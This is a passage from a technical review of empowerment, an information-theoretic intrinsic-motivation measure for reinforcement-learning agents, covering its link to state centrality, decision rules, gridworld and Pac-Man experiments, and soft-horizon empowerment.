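Such lists can be treated as points. With three states, the points fill a triangle whose corners represent being in one state for certain. An agent starting from s can produce only some of these points, because moving takes time and its actions may fail. The points it can produce form a polytope, a region with flat sides. This region is large if the agent has good control over what follows from s, and small if every action has much the same result.

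The theorem says that a state's empowerment is the radius of its region:

E(s) = min over q of max over p in the region of D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. Here q is a forecast of where the agent will turn up, made without knowing which skill it has picked, and D(p‖q) measures how badly that forecast fits when the agent follows p. The best q makes the worst misfit as small as possible, and that misfit is the state's empowerment. If an agent can reliably reach any of three states, the best forecast gives each a probability of one third. The misfit is then log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, just as in a count of reachable states. If the actions sometimes fail and lead to one of the other states, the three occupancies move closer to the forecast and the radius shrinks.

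The best skills all lie at corners of the region, at the same distance from the centre. The value can therefore be calculated from the corners, but a 5 × 5 grid with five actions can have up to 5²⁵ of them, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. For each starting cell of such a grid, Ji and colleagues drew 500 random sets of rewards, found the occupancy with the highest reward under each, and ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the results. Missing some corners can only make the estimate too low. On the open grid, the middle cell had the highest estimate.

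Ji and colleagues present the theorem as the formal link between empowerment and centrality that earlier work lacked. The theorem is exact, but it doesn't prove what the 2008 scatter plots suggested. The centre in its formula is a distribution over future states rather than a place where the agent could stand, and the distances are differences between distributions rather than numbers of moves. The proof uses a general identity for channel capacity, so the theorem holds in every world, including the 100-cell corridor. Whether the state with the largest region in this sense also has the highest closeness still depends on the world and on γ.

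They come nearer to ordinary distance with a second result, about hitting times. Suppose the agent makes repeated attempts from s to end up in a state g, and each attempt stops at a random time. If it picks a new skill at random for every attempt, it needs 1/p(g|s) attempts on average. If it uses the same skill z every time, it needs 1/p(g|s, z). With the best set of skills, empowerment is the average of

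log₂(attempts with random skills) − log₂(attempts with one skill)

where the average runs over the skills and the states that they lead to. At a crossroads with four reliable skills, each leading to its own room, an agent choosing at random needs four attempts on average to end up in a given room. An agent committed to the right skill needs one. The difference is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1, or 2 bits. Empowerment is high in places where it matters which skill the agent commits to. The formula counts attempts, however, and closeness counts moves. Ji and colleagues prove a similar result for a variant in which the agent continues from wherever the last skill left it, which is closer to an actual journey.

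### Gaps in walls, and a key

They illustrated the hitting-time result with bottlenecks, cells that every route between two regions must pass through. On an open 8 × 8 grid, empowerment is highest in the middle. They then divided the grid with a wall that had a narrow gap, either halfway along or in a corner. With γ = 0.95, the high values moved to the gap in both cases, but with γ = 0.5 they moved only to the central gap.

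Counting cells in a similar world shows why the timescale matters. This world has two rooms of 5 × 5 cells, joined by a gap one cell wide in the middle of the wall between them.

| Horizon n | Cells reachable from the gap | Cells reachable from the centre of a room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 19 | 22 |
| 4 | 29 | 27 |
| 5 | 39 | 30 |

In one step, the agent can reach only as many cells from the gap as from the corner of a room. The gap first gives access to more cells than the centre of a room at four steps, when the agent has time to get well into either room. At five steps, the agent can reach 39 cells from the gap and 30 from the centre of a room. The gap is also more central, with an average distance of 4.2 moves to the other cells, compared with 4.9 from the centre of a room.

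The gap has only two open neighbours, so it isn't a junction, a cell where several routes meet. The centre of a room has four open neighbours but isn't a bottleneck, because an agent can walk around it. A bottleneck also isn't always central. In the room with the corridor, the second-to-last corridor cell is a bottleneck because every route to the corridor's end passes through it, but only one cell lies beyond it. An agent can reach 5 cells from there in three steps, compared with 12 from the doorway, and the cell's distances add up to 46, the second-worst total in that world. Ji and colleagues title their hitting-time result "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states", but the formula applies to every state and doesn't define a bottleneck. The evidence for the title comes from the walled grids, where the gap joins two large areas. An agent that prefers high empowerment should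 therefore choose to wait in a doorway between two large rooms rather than in the doorway of a cupboard.

Another of their grids distinguishes central states from central places, because a state also includes whether the agent has a key. The grid is 5 × 5 with internal walls, and the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway. The key is at the top of the hallway, and the agent can pick it up or put it back only there. Without the key, the agent can't enter large parts of the grid. The most empowered state was being in the middle cell with the key, and an agent trained to seek high empowerment fetched the key and carried it there.

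The middle cell without the key is the same place on the floor as the middle cell with it, but a different node in the state graph, and the agent can reach fewer states quickly from there. This state isn't a trap, because the agent can always go back for the key. It scores lower only because fetching the key takes time, which matters under a discount (here γ = 0.99). The result doesn't show that the agent understood tools, because the world model included the key's effect on which cells the agent could enter, and the calculation treated picking it up like any other move to a better-connected state.

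### Whether a central state helps with unknown rewards

People usually care about central positions because they expect them to be useful later. Salge and colleagues proposed that seeking empowerment, without regard to any task, produces behaviour that helps with a range of tasks. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for an agent that learns its task only after it has taken up a position.

In their set-up, the agent is in state s with a fixed set of skills. Each state then receives a reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, so that no state is likelier than another to be worth visiting. The agent learns the rewards and picks the skill with the highest average reward. Let J be what it can expect to earn this way. For worlds with a finite number of states, they prove that

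J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where I is the information that the choice of skill carries about the agent's future state. For the best set of skills, I is the state's empowerment. The proof uses natural logarithms, and in bits the bound comes to about 0.34 units of reward per bit. Because the rewards average zero, an agent with no influence over its future can expect nothing, so this is a guaranteed gain from having a choice. It is closest to the true gain when the agent has firm control over a few destinations, and it becomes looser as the number of destinations grows.

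A guaranteed minimum doesn't rank states, as Ji and colleagues show with an example. From one state, an agent can reliably reach either of two destinations, giving an empowerment of 1 bit. From another, it can aim for any of three, but reaches the intended one only 77% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two, giving 0.57 bits. The state with two reliable options has higher empowerment, but its expected reward is about 0.80, compared with 0.95 for the state with three.

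Part of that difference comes from their scaling, which makes rewards more variable in worlds with more states. If the rewards had the same spread in both cases, the reliable pair would stay narrowly ahead. But the pair would fall behind once the agent could hit each of the three targets 80% of the time, even though the state with three targets would then have only 0.66 bits of empowerment. So a state with lower empowerment can still be the better place to wait for a task.

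The guarantee does not hold in a continuous world. Ji and colleagues describe an agent with K skills, each leading to a different point inside a ball of radius ε. If the agent can tell the points apart, it has γ log₂ K bits of empowerment, which grows without limit as skills are added. But if rewards change by at most one unit per unit of distance, the skills differ in value by at most 2γε, which can be arbitrarily small. The agent can therefore have very high empowerment even when all its skills are worth nearly the same.

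In a gridworld, the theorem avoids this problem by assuming that neighbouring cells have unrelated rewards, which is a strong assumption for a maze. If food in one cell makes food in the next cell more likely, some of the cells counted are nearly equivalent to the agent.

The other counterexample keeps the finite world but makes some rewards more likely than others. Ji and colleagues show that empowerment can then be arbitrarily large while J is exactly zero. This happens, for example, when the reward may vary but is always the same at all K destinations, so the agent gains nothing by choosing among them. In a less extreme case, food in a maze only ever appears at the end of a corridor, and the agent does best to wait there even though the dead end has the fewest options.

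Some outside knowledge of what matters would avoid both failures. The follow-up work, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), uses such knowledge to restrict which variables count towards empowerment, which it estimates in much larger worlds. In Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools, it counts only changes to the agent's inventory. If health and hunger had counted too, a skill for losing health would have added to the agent's empowerment, because it leads to a distinguishable result. In a simulated world with a walking robot and a ball, one version counts all 42 variables, including the robot's joint angles, and another counts only the ball's position. What it means to be well placed differs between the two versions, even though the robot and the arena are the same.

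## Turning the map into movement

An empowerment map produces movement only once the programmer adds a decision rule. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) notes more generally that theories of intrinsic motivation, which explain behaviour without outside rewards, are usually not tied to any particular way of selecting actions. Most of the gridworld work uses one of three rules. With the same map, one of them can keep an agent in a single cell for ever while another keeps it roaming.

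### Three decision rules

Under the greedy rule, the agent compares the states it could be in after one action and moves to the one with the highest n-step empowerment:

a = argmax over a of Σ p(s′|s, a) Eₙ(s′)

The sum runs over the possible results s′ of action a. Without noise, each action has only one result, so its score is the empowerment of the state it leads to.

```
repeat:
    for each action a:
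        score[a] = sum over s' of p(s'|s,a) * E[s']
    take the action with the highest score (ties at random)
    s = the new state
```

The agent reads the map at positions one move away, so anything within n + 1 moves of where it stands can affect its choice. It plans only its next move.

The sequence rule uses a by-product of the empowerment calculation. To find Eₙ(s), a program has to find p*, the distribution over n-step sequences that shares the most information with the final state. The agent draws a sequence from p*, carries out all of it, and starts again from wherever it ends up:

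p* = argmax over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), then aⁿ ~ p*

```
repeat:
    find p*, the best distribution over n-step sequences from s
    draw one sequence from p*
    carry out all n actions
    s = the new state
```

In some versions, the agent picks the sequence that contributes most to the current state's empowerment instead of drawing one at random. Without noise this makes little difference, since every reachable state contributes equally. Either way, the rule doesn't favour destinations that have high empowerment themselves.

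The discounted-sum rule treats the map as a reward. The agent follows the policy, a choice of action for every state, that collects the most empowerment over time:

π = argmax over π of E[Σ γᵗ E(sₜ)]

Here the outer E is an average over what might happen and the inner one is the map. Value iteration, the planning method described earlier, finds the policy:

```
V[s] = 0 for every state s
repeat until V stops changing:
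    for each state s:
        V[s] = E[s] + γ * (max over a of sum over s' of p(s'|s,a) * V[s'])
in each state, take the action with the highest sum of p(s'|s,a) * V[s']
```

A greedy agent can get stuck on a minor peak of the map that a discounted-sum agent can leave. Suppose an agent stands on a cell worth 3 bits, three moves away from a cell worth 4 bits. The two cells between them are worth 2 bits each. The greedy agent never leaves, because its next move would take it to a cell worth one bit less. Compared with staying, the discounted-sum agent loses one bit on each of the first two steps and gains one bit on every step after that, so it leaves if γ is above about 0.71. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* describes an empowerment-maximising policy in a deterministic world as leading to the state with the most reachable futures. For a greedy agent, that is true only if empowerment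 increases with every move towards that state.

The discounted total differs from the empowerment of a longer horizon. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* that the information a whole path of actions shares with a whole path of states is not the sum of the per-step empowerment values. An agent that stands for ten steps in a place with four options collects 2 bits ten times (less the discount), though it has the same four options throughout. The rule still works for scoring policies, but its total can't be read as a number of futures.

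### What the rules do in the room with a corridor

In the 3 × 3 room with a four-cell corridor, the best cell is the room's centre at a horizon of two and the doorway at a horizon of three. The table lists how many cells the agent can reach from each point on the route from the corridor's end into the room.

| Horizon n | Corridor's end | Third corridor cell | Second | First | Doorway | Room's centre |
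|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

At n = 2, a greedy agent that starts at the corridor's end moves to a cell with a higher count at every step and reaches the centre after five moves. It stops there because the centre has a count of 10 and the best neighbour, the doorway, has 9. At n = 3, the same agent stops at the doorway after four moves. If it starts in the centre, it moves one cell to the doorway and stays there.

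Ties are harmless at these two horizons. From a far corner of the room, the agent has two equally good moves, and either one lets it reach the centre on the following move. At n = 1, ties matter. After the agent's first step away from the end of the corridor, staying still scores as well as moving on. If it breaks ties by staying, it remains one cell from the end forever. If it breaks them at random, it reaches the doorway after nine steps on average, then drifts between the doorway and the centre. A discounted-sum agent with the same one-step map walks straight out, because the doorway's higher value spreads back down the corridor. From n = 7 on, every cell has the same count, so a greedy agent that breaks ties at random wanders.

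An agent following the sequence rule doesn't settle at any horizon. From the doorway at n = 3, it is equally likely to end in any of 12 cells, including the third corridor cell. In a noiseless maze where every move can be undone, the share of sequences that end in a given cell approaches that cell's share of all the counts. Here that share is 10% for the doorway and 3% for the corridor's end, compared with 8% each if the agent visited all 13 cells equally. So the rule favours well-connected cells only weakly, and only because more routes lead to them.

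### Being in control and exerting control

Behind the contrast between settling and roaming lies the distinction between potential and effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues trace it to Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, a doctoral thesis with a section on potential and actual information flow. Effective empowerment belongs to a set of skills rather than to the state they start from, and their definition of it has no maximum:

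effective empowerment = I(Z; S₊ | s), for the skills the agent actually has

Z is the number of the skill, where each skill is equally likely to be picked, and S₊ is the later state. The state's potential empowerment is the highest value that any set of skills could reach.

At a horizon of three, an agent in the doorway can reach 12 cells, so its potential empowerment is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, whatever it does. Its effective empowerment depends on its skills: zero if they all consist of standing still, 2 bits if it has four that reliably lead to four different cells, and the full 3.58 bits if it has 12 that reliably lead to 12 different cells.

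Ji and colleagues trained policies for both quantities on a simulated hill. Like the hiker described earlier, agents seeking potential empowerment climbed to the top and stayed there, while those seeking effective empowerment set off down different trails. In general, the first kind of agent travels to a well-placed state and stops, and the second spreads out from wherever it starts. The sequence rule is a simple case of seeking effective empowerment, restricted to fixed action sequences. Its distribution p* maximises effective empowerment from the present state but doesn't move the agent towards a better state.

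Common skill-learning methods optimise effective empowerment. The agent practises many numbered skills while a second network, a classifier, predicts the skill in use from the states the agent visits. The agent earns a reward when the prediction is correct, so the skills come to lead to different places. These methods generally assume a fixed starting state, so they don't test whether another would be better. Ji and colleagues complain that recent work doesn't always distinguish the two quantities. The confusion matters to readers because some "empowered" agents head for junctions while others head away from them.

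Skill learning can still supply the map. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues train two policies together. The first learns the skills. The classifier's average success at identifying a sample of skills carried out from a given state gives an estimate of that state's potential empowerment. The second, the climbing policy, follows the discounted-sum rule with this estimate as its reward. In each training episode, the agent follows the climbing policy and then carries out a randomly chosen skill from the state it reaches, which tests how much it can do from there. They report that in Crafter, the survival game, their agents made and used tools and built houses at night, when enemies appear.

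Apart from errors in the classifier, the estimate can only be too low, because the skills may not be the best ones available. An agent trained this way therefore seeks states that score highly given the skills it has learned so far. A state with many options may get a low estimate until the agent has practised there, which could keep it from going back to practise.

### Settling at a peak: the four-room comparison

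A greedy agent that can stand still stays on the first peak it reaches, because visiting a state doesn't lower that state's score. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard this as a fault. Their theory, the maximum occupancy principle, holds that agents try to fill as much of the space of possible paths as they can. The researchers tested it against empowerment in the four-room gridworld mentioned earlier.

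Each room is 5 × 5 cells, with an opening in the middle of each wall it shares with a neighbour and food in the corner farthest from the openings. The grid has 104 cells in total. The agent has up to nine actions, which are moving in each of the eight directions and standing still. It has an energy level between 0 and 100, which falls by one at every step and rises at the food. The agent dies when its energy reaches zero. A state is a cell and an energy level, so there are 10,504 states.

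The empowered agent started in the centre of a room with 30 units of energy. It followed the greedy rule with five-step empowerment, choosing at random between ties. The path-occupancy agent instead maximised the discounted total of its action entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. Its value function and policy are

V(s) = ln Σ exp(γV(s′)) and π(a|s) = exp(γV(s′)) / Σ exp(γV(s′))

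where s′ is the state that action a leads to, the sums run over the available actions, and γ was 0.99. It acts at random, but leans towards moves that leave it more room to act at random later. When its energy is low, almost all the probability falls on the way to the food.

The empowered agent preferred the middle of a room, went to the food when its energy was low, and kept alternating between the two. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that it visited only a "restricted portion of the arena". The path-occupancy agent entered all four rooms and, except when the food provided little energy, visited every cell at least once in an episode of 50,000 steps. The agents differed in a similar way when balancing a pole on a cart. The empowered agent held the pole close to upright, the state with the highest empowerment, while the path-occupancy agent kept swinging it from side to side. Ramírez-Ruiz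 and colleagues conclude that their principle produces much more variable behaviour, and that a drawback of empowerment is that agents stay near the best states without developing a varied repertoire.

The observation is sound, but the comparison changes several things at once. The agents value different things. The empowered agent also looks only five steps ahead and chooses the best next state, while the path-occupancy agent plans over its whole future, with a discount that reaches about a hundred steps. The comparison judges the agents on variability, which is close to what the path-occupancy agent is designed to maximise. An empowered agent with the sequence rule would have kept moving too, so the result counts more against seeking empowerment greedily than against empowerment as a measure. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review, lists empowerment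 among the theories that produce complex behaviour by promoting varied paths of actions and states. That description fits the sequence rule much better than it fits the greedy agent.

The agent also settled in a slightly odd place. In five moves, an agent can reach 47 cells from the middle of a room and 73 from an opening, if it can move diagonally around the corners of the walls. (If it can't, both numbers are smaller, but the opening's is still larger.) The count rises on the way from the middle to the opening, so a greedy agent that counted only cells should have gone there. The energy level probably explains why this one didn't. Two routes that end in the same cell with different amounts of energy lead to different states, and there are many such pairs near the food. If so, the agent stayed in one room partly because energy was counted as an outcome, and it might have gone to the openings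 if its sensor had reported only position.

### Whether empowerment was meant for exploring

A defender of empowerment can answer that Klyubin and colleagues proposed it as a utility function, which ranks situations, and that nobody proposed it as a method of exploration. On this view, an agent that finds the best-connected state and stays there until a task turns up has done what it should, even if it never visits the other rooms.

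I think this answer is right about the definition but too generous to the literature. Salge and colleagues also present empowerment as a tool for decision making. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* used the greedy rule to produce behaviour, and then used empowerment to guide the agent while it learned a model of its world. The paper calls this use as a heuristic for exploration an "important side effect", so exploration wasn't the main purpose, but the paper still recommends it. Empowerment was attractive because it needs only a local calculation, whereas a conventional planner has to look far enough ahead to include its target. The greedy rule can lead an agent into new territory while its empowerment is still rising, but it doesn't move the agent any farther once it reaches a peak on a map it treats as accurate.

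### Empowerment as preparation for a task

If seeking empowerment is a good way to wait for a task, it should help once the task arrives. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, using a maze-like gridworld with the usual five actions. They first trained agents with the empowerment map as the only reward (the discounted-sum rule). They then trained the same agents to reach a goal cell (fine-tuning) and measured how quickly they learned.

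A plain 32-step map of their world was almost flat, as maps with long horizons tend to be. They therefore added up the maps for all horizons up to the length of an episode, H, giving the longer ones less weight:

E_λ(s) = Σ λᵏ Eₖ₊₁(s), for k from 0 to H, with λ = 0.95

This λ weights horizons within the score of a single state, while the γ of the discounted-sum rule weights the states the agent visits later. The sum also differs from the discounted empowerment of Ji and colleagues, which has a single outcome at a random time. Adding up the horizons works because a flat map adds the same amount to every cell and so doesn't change the ranking. In the room with the corridor, for example, the maps rank the centre and the doorway differently, but the weighted sum puts the doorway first for any λ above about 0.73. Schneider and colleagues likewise found that their results depended on n when they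 used a single horizon, but hardly at all on λ.

They tried five learning algorithms. REINFORCE adjusts a policy after whole episodes, based on the total reward that followed each action, which makes its updates noisy. The second algorithm reduces this noise by adding a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. An actor-critic learns such estimates step by step, and PPO adds further safeguards against erratic updates. DQN learns the value of each action and takes the one with the highest value. The first three algorithms received the agent's location and learned one goal at a time, with 835 runs per algorithm to cover every possible goal. PPO and DQN received images of the agent and a randomly placed goal.

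| Learner | Effect of pre-training on later learning |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | clearly faster than starting from scratch |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | a gain at least as large |
| Actor-critic | faster, by a smaller margin |
| PPO | no clear gain and no harm |
| DQN | faster learning and a better final result, though the difference is small |

Schneider and colleagues suspect that pre-training stabilizes noisy learning, which would explain why it did little for PPO, whose updates are already stable. They didn't test this explanation separately. The learners also differed in their observations and in how they met their goals, so the table can't show that the algorithm alone caused the difference.

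With REINFORCE, they also compared decision rules. Some agents learned to move towards states with high empowerment, while others learned the distribution that achieves the empowerment of the current state, which is close to the sequence rule. Both kinds later learned their goals faster than agents without pre-training. Those that had moved towards high empowerment learned fastest, even though they had tended to settle in one place.

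The test suits empowerment well, because it averages over goals in every cell, and a central position is most useful when the goal could be anywhere. It compares versions of empowerment with each other and with agents trained from scratch, but not with an agent rewarded simply for having a short average distance to all other cells. Such an agent might have done as well, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from empowerment and how much from learning to walk to the middle of the maze. The saving also applies only to fine-tuning. Someone still has to compute the map and pre-train the agent, which makes much more sense if the agent will face many tasks in the same world than if it will face one.

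## Avoiding dead ends and traps

A dead end scores low on an empowerment map because the agent can leave it in only one direction. In n steps, an agent in a long corridor can reach n + 1 cells from the closed end, counting its own, and 2n + 1 from the middle, where it can go either way. At a horizon of five, it can reach 6 cells from the end and 11 from the middle. Each move away from the end adds one cell to the count, so an agent that follows the greedy rule leaves the dead end.

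The count stops rising once the agent is n moves from the end, because the end no longer limits where it can go. By then the exit must be close enough for the next cell to score higher, or the agent may stop. If the corridor opens into the middle of one side of a large room, a greedy agent walks straight out of any corridor up to 2n cells long. In a longer one, it reaches a stretch where neighbouring cells score the same, and may stop there if it breaks ties by staying. A horizon of five is therefore enough for a corridor of ten cells but not always for one of eleven. An agent that stops can still recover, because the way out remains open.

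Salge and colleagues claim more broadly that empowerment has an "inbuilt incentive" to avoid behaviour that leaves a robot stuck, because having no options is bad for empowerment. This is true of the stuck state itself, which has zero empowerment. But an agent can have many options just before it loses them all, and whether it avoids the loss depends on how it uses the measure.

### All reachable states count alike

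Anthony lists this among the problems of empowerment under the heading "All States are Equal". Two starting states have the same three-step empowerment if the agent can reach equally many distinct states from each. Perhaps the agent can do nothing more in any of the states it reaches from the first, while those it reaches from the second offer even more options than it had at the start. Their three-step empowerment is still the same. (Anthony calls the first case a "dead end", but the agent can't walk back out, so here it counts as a trap.)

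He considers this a serious weakness in a method for choosing actions, because the calculation gives no information about how much control the agent would have afterwards.

A longer horizon helps the agent avoid pits, because it can only ever reach one state from a pit, while it can reach more and more states from an open cell. But whatever the horizon, all states reachable at the last step count equally, so a pit reached at that step adds as much to the total as the doorway to a large hall.

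### A fork with pits on one side

This example was computed for this report and doesn't come from a published study. An agent stands at a fork, F, with two one-way exits. One leads to X, a cell with a separate pit on each of its four sides. The other leads to Y, the middle cell on one side of a 3 × 3 room. The agent can stand still at X and anywhere in the room, but it can't return to F or climb out of a pit. It senses its exact position, including which pit it is in.

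| Horizon n | States reachable from X | From Y | From F, if the agent may stay there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 15 |

Suppose first that the agent has to leave F. At n = 1, a greedy agent goes to X, where it can reach five states (X itself and the four pits), compared with four from Y. At n = 2, it goes to Y, where it can reach seven cells of the room, compared with still only five states from X.

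Once at X, the greedy agent stays there permanently, because standing still keeps it in a state with an empowerment of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, while every pit has zero. It survives, but it has given up the whole room for a cell where every action except standing still is fatal. The discounted-sum rule doesn't prevent this. With the one-step map, the agent collects 2.32 bits per step at X from the moment it arrives. In the room, it collects only 2 bits at Y before it can reach the centre, which also has 2.32, so the rule favours X whatever the discount.

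If the agent could not stand still at X, its next move would kill it. X would still have four reachable states at n = 1, the same number as Y, so a greedy agent that breaks ties at random would go to X half the time.

Now suppose the agent may also stay at F. At n = 1 it still goes to X. At n = 2 it never leaves F, because it can reach ten states from there and only seven from Y. Waiting at a fork can be sensible for an agent that expects a task later, since the room remains available, but here the agent stays because of the pits. Without them, it could reach six states from F at n = 2, one fewer than from Y, and it would go into the room.

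The agent's choice can depend on whether different deaths count as different outcomes. If the sensor gave the same reading in every pit, X would have only two distinguishable outcomes at any horizon, and the greedy agent would choose Y over X even at n = 1. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a predator by making all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead. This makes a dead agent's empowerment zero, but a living agent may still be able to choose among several places to die, each of which adds to its count of outcomes.

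The sequence rule treats a pit like any other reachable state. If the agent has to leave F and n = 2, it can end in nine states, namely the four pits, X and four cells of the room, each with probability 1/9. If it ends at X, it draws again from five states, four of which are pits, so it eventually falls into one. Its total chance of ending in a pit is therefore 5/9, or 56%. At n = 4, the whole room is within reach and the chance drops to 5/14, or 36%, where it stays for longer horizons.

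### The soft horizon

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed soft-horizon empowerment in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (2014) to tell such states apart. They started from the observation that human players seem to examine a few moves exactly and have only a hazy idea of what comes after. Similarly, the agent chooses among sequences of n actions and uses m further steps to forecast what it could still do after each sequence.

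The calculation has six steps:

1. List the n-step sequences. Without noise, keep just one for each state that the agent can reach.
2. Extend each of these with every possible sequence of m further actions, and find where the agent would be after n + m steps.
3. Run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the extended sequences. This gives the distribution over them that achieves the full (n + m)-step empowerment, and shows how much each sequence a contributes to it: I(a;S) = p(a) Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].
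4. Build a second channel, from the first n actions alone to the state after n + m steps, by averaging over the continuations: p(sₜ₊ₙ₊ₘ|aⁿ) = Σ p(sₜ₊ₙ₊ₘ|aⁿ, aᵐ) / (number of continuations).
5. Use this channel to sort the n-step sequences into a chosen number of groups, so that sequences with overlapping futures go together.
6. In each group, add up the contributions from step 3 over all the continuations of each n-step sequence, and keep the sequence with the highest total.

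The soft-horizon channel takes only the first n actions as input, so the later state is evidence about what those n actions lead to. Raising the horizon from n to n + m would instead make all n + m actions the input.

For the grouping, Anthony and colleagues use the information bottleneck, a method that compresses one variable while preserving what it reveals about another. Here it replaces the sequences Aⁿ with groups G, chosen to minimise

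I(G; Aⁿ) − β I(G; Sₜ₊ₙ₊ₘ)

The first term rewards simple groups, and the second rewards groups that still predict where the agent will be. β is set to 3. The method starts from a random grouping and can settle on a poor one, so the final grouping is the best of 200 runs.

The overlap between two sequences' futures is called "strategic affinity", and the groups of sequences are called "strategies". On an empty grid without the extra m steps, neighbouring cells count as no more alike than cells at opposite ends of the grid, so the grouping becomes arbitrary once there are fewer groups than end cells. With the extra steps, sequences that end near each other share many later states and fall into the same group.

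The forecast also changes which sequence represents a group. Without it, the method favoured sequences whose end state no other sequence reaches. The end of a corridor exactly n moves away is such a state, so the method could lead an agent into a dead end. With the forecast, the chosen sequences in a walled gridworld ended well away from the walls, where the agent had more room to continue.

### What the forecast changes at the fork

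The fork gives a numerical example of the effect, again computed for this report. Suppose the agent has to leave F, n is 2, and the programmer asks for a single group, so the agent takes the sequence with the best forecast. Without noise, every end state is worth the same, and the extended sequences that lead to it share the credit equally. The table gives the credit for each two-step sequence in units of one end state, with five actions per step.

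| Where the agent is after two steps | Credit with m = 0 | Credit with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In one of the pits | 1 | 0.83 |
| At X | 1 | 1.67 |
| At Y | 1 | 1.40 |
| In a corner next to Y | 1 | 1.45 |
| In the centre of the room | 1 | 2.70 |

With no forecast (m = 0), all nine sequences tie and the choice is arbitrary. One step of forecast is enough for the agent to choose the centre of the room. When a sequence leads into a pit, every continuation ends in that same pit, and the sequence shares the credit for that end state with the route that waits at X before falling in.

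The method can still fail in the same way as a greedy agent. If n = 1, the agent chooses only between X and Y. With m = 1 it chooses X, because five end states lie beyond X and four beyond Y. It needs m = 2 to choose Y. With the soft horizon, all states count alike at step n + m instead of at step n, so the agent still can't detect dangers that first take effect after step n + m. The user also still has to choose both n and m.

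The forecast is also inconsistent, because the grouping assumes that the agent picks its last m actions at random, whereas the credit assumes the distribution that maximises empowerment. Anthony and colleagues mention a version that needs less computation and treats the last m actions as random throughout, but they expect its forecasts to be less accurate and its groups less consistent. Sharing credit also penalises states that the agent could reach in other ways. One agent prefers to step well away from a wall between two rooms, which Anthony describes as an artefact of the forecast.

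A longer forecast also takes more computing time. The programmer can merge sequences that reach the same state during the first n steps, but Anthony and colleagues had not yet done this for the second part, so the computing time grew exponentially with m.

### Three pursuers in a maze

Anthony and colleagues tested the method in a maze modelled on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase a player. They removed the pills and points and measured performance by how many steps the player survived, but gave the algorithm no goal and no reward for surviving.

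At each step the player moves first. It can't choose to stand still, but moving into a wall has the same effect. Three ghosts then move in turn, each along the shortest path to the player's new position. If two paths are equally short, a ghost picks one at random. A path with another ghost already on it counts as eight steps longer, which makes the ghosts approach from different sides. Without this penalty they follow one another in a chain and are easy to escape. Anthony and colleagues used three ghosts because, with four, the player usually died too soon for the settings to make a measurable difference.

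The player had a model of how the ghosts moved and could draw four samples of their possible positions after any move. The game had no special state for death. Once a ghost caught the player, the player's moves no longer had any effect, the ghosts gathered around it, and the board soon stopped changing, so the rules alone brought the player's empowerment to zero.

The researchers varied n from 1 to 4 and m from 0 to 4, and always asked for a single group so that the player chose one sequence. For each combination of n and m, they played 100 games from each of three starting positions, for a total of 6,000 games.

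Survival generally improved as n grew when m was 1 or more, but not when m was 0. Each increase in m also lengthened survival, though the gains levelled off at the higher values of n. From one starting position, the player needed a combined horizon, n + m, of three or four steps to survive for long. Games with n = 2 went better than the general trend would suggest. Anthony and colleagues attributed this to the layout of the maze around one of the starting positions, since the effect weakened when they started the player elsewhere.

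The most informative comparison is between two players whose calculations both cover four steps, one with n = 4 and m = 0 and the other with n = 1 and m = 3. Only the second survives longer than a player that considers a single step. Both calculations include the ghosts' moves and the possibility of capture, so the benefit comes from using the later steps to compare the earlier ones, not merely from simulating further ahead.

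The experiment is weaker evidence that the soft horizon is a good way to play the game. With m = 0, the player has almost no reason to prefer one sequence to another, so it's a weak baseline. Anthony and colleagues did not compare their method with a player that simply keeps as far as possible from the nearest ghost, which might have done as well. They weren't trying to match the best Pac-Man programs, and they acknowledge that the rules of a game often contain part of its goal. Capture ends all of the player's influence in this game, so a method that preserves influence will also favour survival.

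### Keeping a pursuer close behind

The player also often let one ghost get into the cell directly behind it, sometimes moving back and forth between two cells until the ghost arrived. It did not do this when other ghosts were near enough to surround it. Anthony at first thought this was a bug and spent some time trying to fix it. Players call the tactic kiting, and he had used it himself in various games without knowing the name.

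Anthony and colleagues give two reasons for it. A ghost directly behind the player has only one shortest path to the player, so its next move is certain and the player can better predict the results of its own moves. The player also gains another option, because it can turn round and be caught when it chooses.

The second reason is a form of the earlier objection. Being caught on purpose counts as an outcome that the player controls, so a nearby ghost can raise the player's empowerment partly by giving it the option of dying. The researchers did not measure how much each reason contributes. Replaying the same games without counting capture as an outcome would show whether the player still waits for the ghost. The researchers say it is hard to predict whether taking such risks would be desirable elsewhere.

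### Why greedy agents can avoid capture

When m = 0, which Anthony and colleagues call equivalent to standard empowerment, their player made no attempt to escape. This seems to conflict with the idea that seeking empowerment makes an agent avoid death. Yet the agent in the four-room gridworld used ordinary five-step empowerment and went to the food when its energy ran low.

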